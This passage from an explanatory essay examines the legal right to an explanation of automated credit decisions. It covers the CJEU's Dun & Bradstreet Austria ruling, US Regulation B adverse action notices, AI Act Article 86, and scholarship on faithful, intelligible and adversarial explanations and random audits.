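The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. A false formula can easily be made to fit one person's score. Suppose the bank that blamed low income backed up its letter with "score = 4.0 − 0.1 × income in thousands". If the applicant earns 20,000, this gives 2.0, which is her true score, so she can't tell that the formula is false. But if the approved customer in the opening example, whose score was −2.1, also earns 20,000, the formula would give him 2.0 as well. A list of other people's scores would help show that the formula is false, but it could also reveal their personal data, and the Vienna court asked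 how to protect those people.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. This largely settled the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A scoring firm can therefore owe the explanation even when another company refused the customer.

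The Court began with the word "meaningful", which differs between translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", while the English and German words can refer to either intelligibility or value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. They can't do that properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

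CK was therefore entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system was. The Court added that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could, however, accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

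Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its method on the grounds of trade secrecy alone. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, notes that the GDPR also overrides national rules, such as the one Austria had, that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

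### Who checks that the explanation is true

"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, and "intelligible" requires it to fit human understanding. An organisation has to meet both requirements. Most applicants would not understand the bank's formula, and the letter about low income would not be faithful to the model. The 2021 US standards report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues lists the same two requirements as separate principles, though its principles are voluntary and the Court's ruling is binding. The report also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer.

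The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision rested on the information she received. It feared that companies could otherwise send false explanations and make the right worthless. The Court of Justice dealt with this as part of a broader question and gave her no express right to verify the explanation. It said that a person can check her personal data under another part of Article 15. This would help the man whose file wrongly contained someone else's missed payments, because he could see the entry and have it corrected. The Court also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent CK.

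But CK had reason to be suspicious only because her good score contradicted the refusal. If the firm had invented a reason that fitted the refusal, such as a low income, she could not have told from the explanation that it was invented.

A data protection authority is in a better position to find out. The GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. Checking a counterfactual can take very little work. If the bank tells the applicant that cutting her credit use to 23% would have got her the loan, an official with the formula can calculate that her score would have been −0.01, just low enough for approval. At 24%, her score would have been 0.02, and the bank would still have refused her.

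It is hard to get an official to check an explanation. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the protected information to an authority or court, but sending a false explanation without claiming secrecy doesn't trigger this review. The customer would have to suspect the falsehood and complain. CK did complain, but more than five years passed between her victory in Vienna and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling.

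France requires more detail from its public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, someone subject to a decision that involved an algorithm can ask for the data and their source, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to her situation, and the operations the software carried out. This is close to the Vienna expert's list. The information would help a skilled adviser find an error, but many recipients would need such an adviser to use it. The law also covers algorithms that only assist an official, but it doesn't cover private lenders.

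### What American lenders must disclose

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, well before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit has to give the principal reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant they can request them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender can't meet it by writing only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards.

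Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It requires less on fit than the Court of Justice does, because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Most readers can guess the direction of a familiar factor's effect, but they may guess wrongly if the model has learned an unusual pattern, such as a score that rises with credit use up to 80% and then dips.

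Lenders may also choose how to select the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with the average of all applicants. The two methods can select different reasons. In the table, each gap is the difference between what a factor adds to the refused applicant's score under the bank's original formula and an invented average for the comparison group.

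| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Gap in score | Average of all applicants | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used | 90% | 50% | **1.2** | 80% | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | **0.8** | 0.5 | **1.2** |
| Years of credit history | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 10 | **0.7** |

If the notice lists two reasons, the first method selects credit use and missed payments, and the second selects missed payments and length of credit history. Both lists contain only factors that the bank scored. But the second list leaves out credit use, the only factor she could change on its own to reverse the refusal without waiting twenty years.

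Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the notices. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to state their grounds are less likely to use unlawful ones. This requires faithfulness, because a lender that refused someone for her race could otherwise give a harmless reason. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. For that, the reason must be both true and something the applicant can act on, and the two notices in the example differ on the second requirement.

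The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued two circulars about complex algorithms. In 2022, it stated that an opaque model doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item on a standard checklist if that item didn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, a rule removed Regulation B's *effects test*, under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its effects on a protected group.

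The duty to give accurate reasons survived these changes, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, also remains. But if the bank's formula scores one group worse because its members have shorter credit histories, the bank could truthfully give "length of credit history" as a reason. Regulation B would no longer offer the effects test as a way to challenge that pattern.

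### When the AI Act's right to explanation applies

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right in Article 86. It covers significant decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness or help to recruit staff. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right can cover a loan officer's decision that relied on a score. The officer's employer would have to explain, for example, whether he could overrule the score, which a table of feature attributions doesn't show. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

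The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. It formally applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before then, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and the Omnibus didn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

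However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended text doesn't settle whether anyone can use Article 86 against a lender before those rules apply. A lender could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 doesn't yet cover it. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list in an annex to the Act, and that credit scoring is already on that list.

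Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps its existing model unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

For loans, a revised Consumer Credit Directive may matter sooner. According to SmarterArticles' blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, human intervention, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The GDPR right, by contrast, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The right to a review also matters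 because an explanation alone doesn't oblige a lender to change anything.

### Knowing without the power to act

In their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the assumption that seeing inside a system leads to accountability. They argued that disclosure may achieve nothing if the people who learn how a system works have no power to change it. An organisation can also disclose so much that readers miss what matters. Ananny and Crawford recommended examining the people and institutions that build, use and oversee a system, as well as its software.

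CK's case supports them. In 2019, she had a final court decision in her favour, and the city council still declined to enforce it. A perfect description of the scoring formula would not have solved that problem. It might have helped her show that the firm's earlier information was false, but she needed an institution willing to act on it.

The AI Act has a similar weakness. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) point out that the Act gives people little besides the right to an explanation and a way to complain. The authority that receives a complaint has no duty to respond or investigate, and the procedure doesn't provide for judicial oversight. The GDPR is stronger here because people can take both organisations and regulators to court.

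Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale wrote in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want action more than an explanation. A refused loan applicant probably does want the loan more than the reasons, but she may still need the reasons. Someone with a wrong entry in their file can demand a correction only after finding the entry, and a reviewer who has no account of the first decision may repeat its mistake.

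### Asking why the rules are what they are

An applicant can understand a rule without knowing whether it is a good one. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that people often conflate. A model is *inscrutable* if nobody can follow its rules, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should predict anything. An inherently interpretable model solves the first problem but may not solve the second. If a bank used a readable rule that refused a loan to everyone who applied on a Tuesday, an applicant could see why she was refused but not why the day she applied should matter.

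Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted institutions to explain why the rules are what they are, and to document the decisions that people made while developing the model. The bank's cutoff is one such decision. It refuses anyone whose probability of default is above one half. That would make sense for a bank that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, it breaks even at

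100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

With a 10% cutoff, even the approved customer whose score was −2.1 would be refused, since his default probability is about 11%. The scoring formula doesn't show why the bank chose a cutoff of 50%. That choice depends on the bank's costs and its appetite for risk, so a regulator would have to ask the people who set the cutoff.

This means that the mechanism includes how the model was developed. Disclosing only the finished model leaves out the choice of training data, the definition of default and the alternatives the developers rejected. A readable model, which Rudin prefers, doesn't supply these facts, and neither does a well-chosen counterfactual. Written records can, although an organisation that writes its own may leave out its less flattering reasons.

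### Explanations from an opponent

In a 2022 paper, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg examined explanations in what they called adversarial contexts, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests. Much other research assumes that the person giving it wants to help. A bank that rejects an application wants its decision to stand, while the applicant may want to overturn it. Post-hoc methods let the bank choose among algorithms, settings and reference customers, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to contest and show the applicant only that one.

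The bank may be able to discourage a refused applicant without lying. It could truthfully tell her that she would qualify if she cut her credit use to 23%, or if she cleared both missed payments and cut her use to 76%. If the bank knew that she could afford only the second option, it could send her the first and expect her to give up. That explanation would be faithful to the model and easy to understand, and it resembles the kind of statement that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. Requiring several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend, would make this harder, but the bank would still choose which ones to include.

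Bordt and his colleagues also doubted that an outside examiner could fix the method's problems. An examiner needs access to the model to test its explanations properly, and with that access could test the model directly. This argument is persuasive for questions about groups, such as whether the bank discriminates by sex, but less so for one applicant's refusal, because she can't learn what to correct from a test of the model across thousands of people.

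### Different disclosures for different people

Accountability can include both the mechanism and the reasons if different people receive different documents. The applicant could get a short list of reasons and a few ways to reverse the decision. An authority could get the model, the training records and the applicant's data. A court could see both sets of documents and decide what the applicant's lawyer needs. This arrangement fits the position that adequacy depends on purpose, and the Court of Justice already uses part of it in its procedure for trade secrets. EU trade-secret law offers another model, in which a court hearing a trade-secret dispute can restrict confidential documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

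The separate disclosures have to describe the same decision. Otherwise, the bank could show the authority an impressive model and send the applicant an unrelated explanation. The Vienna court raised a similar problem when it asked what should happen if the two sets of information differed. As one safeguard, the bank can fix its formula in advance with a cryptographic commitment, so that the authority can confirm it has received the formula the bank used. The authority can then test the applicant's explanation against that formula.

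It would not have to check every explanation. Suppose a bank sends out 300 false ones in a year, and the authority checks a random 1% of all the explanations the bank sends. The chance of finding at least one false explanation is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Random checks could therefore deter a bank from routinely misleading applicants, even when no one complains. They work best for statements with a definite meaning, such as counterfactuals. To check a list of principal reasons, the authority would first have to choose a measure of faithfulness, and lenders would need to know it beforehand.

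A single applicant gets much less protection, since the chance that the authority will check her explanation is only 1%. To improve on that, she needs a way to request a check without evidence of a problem, and the authority needs enough staff to carry it out.
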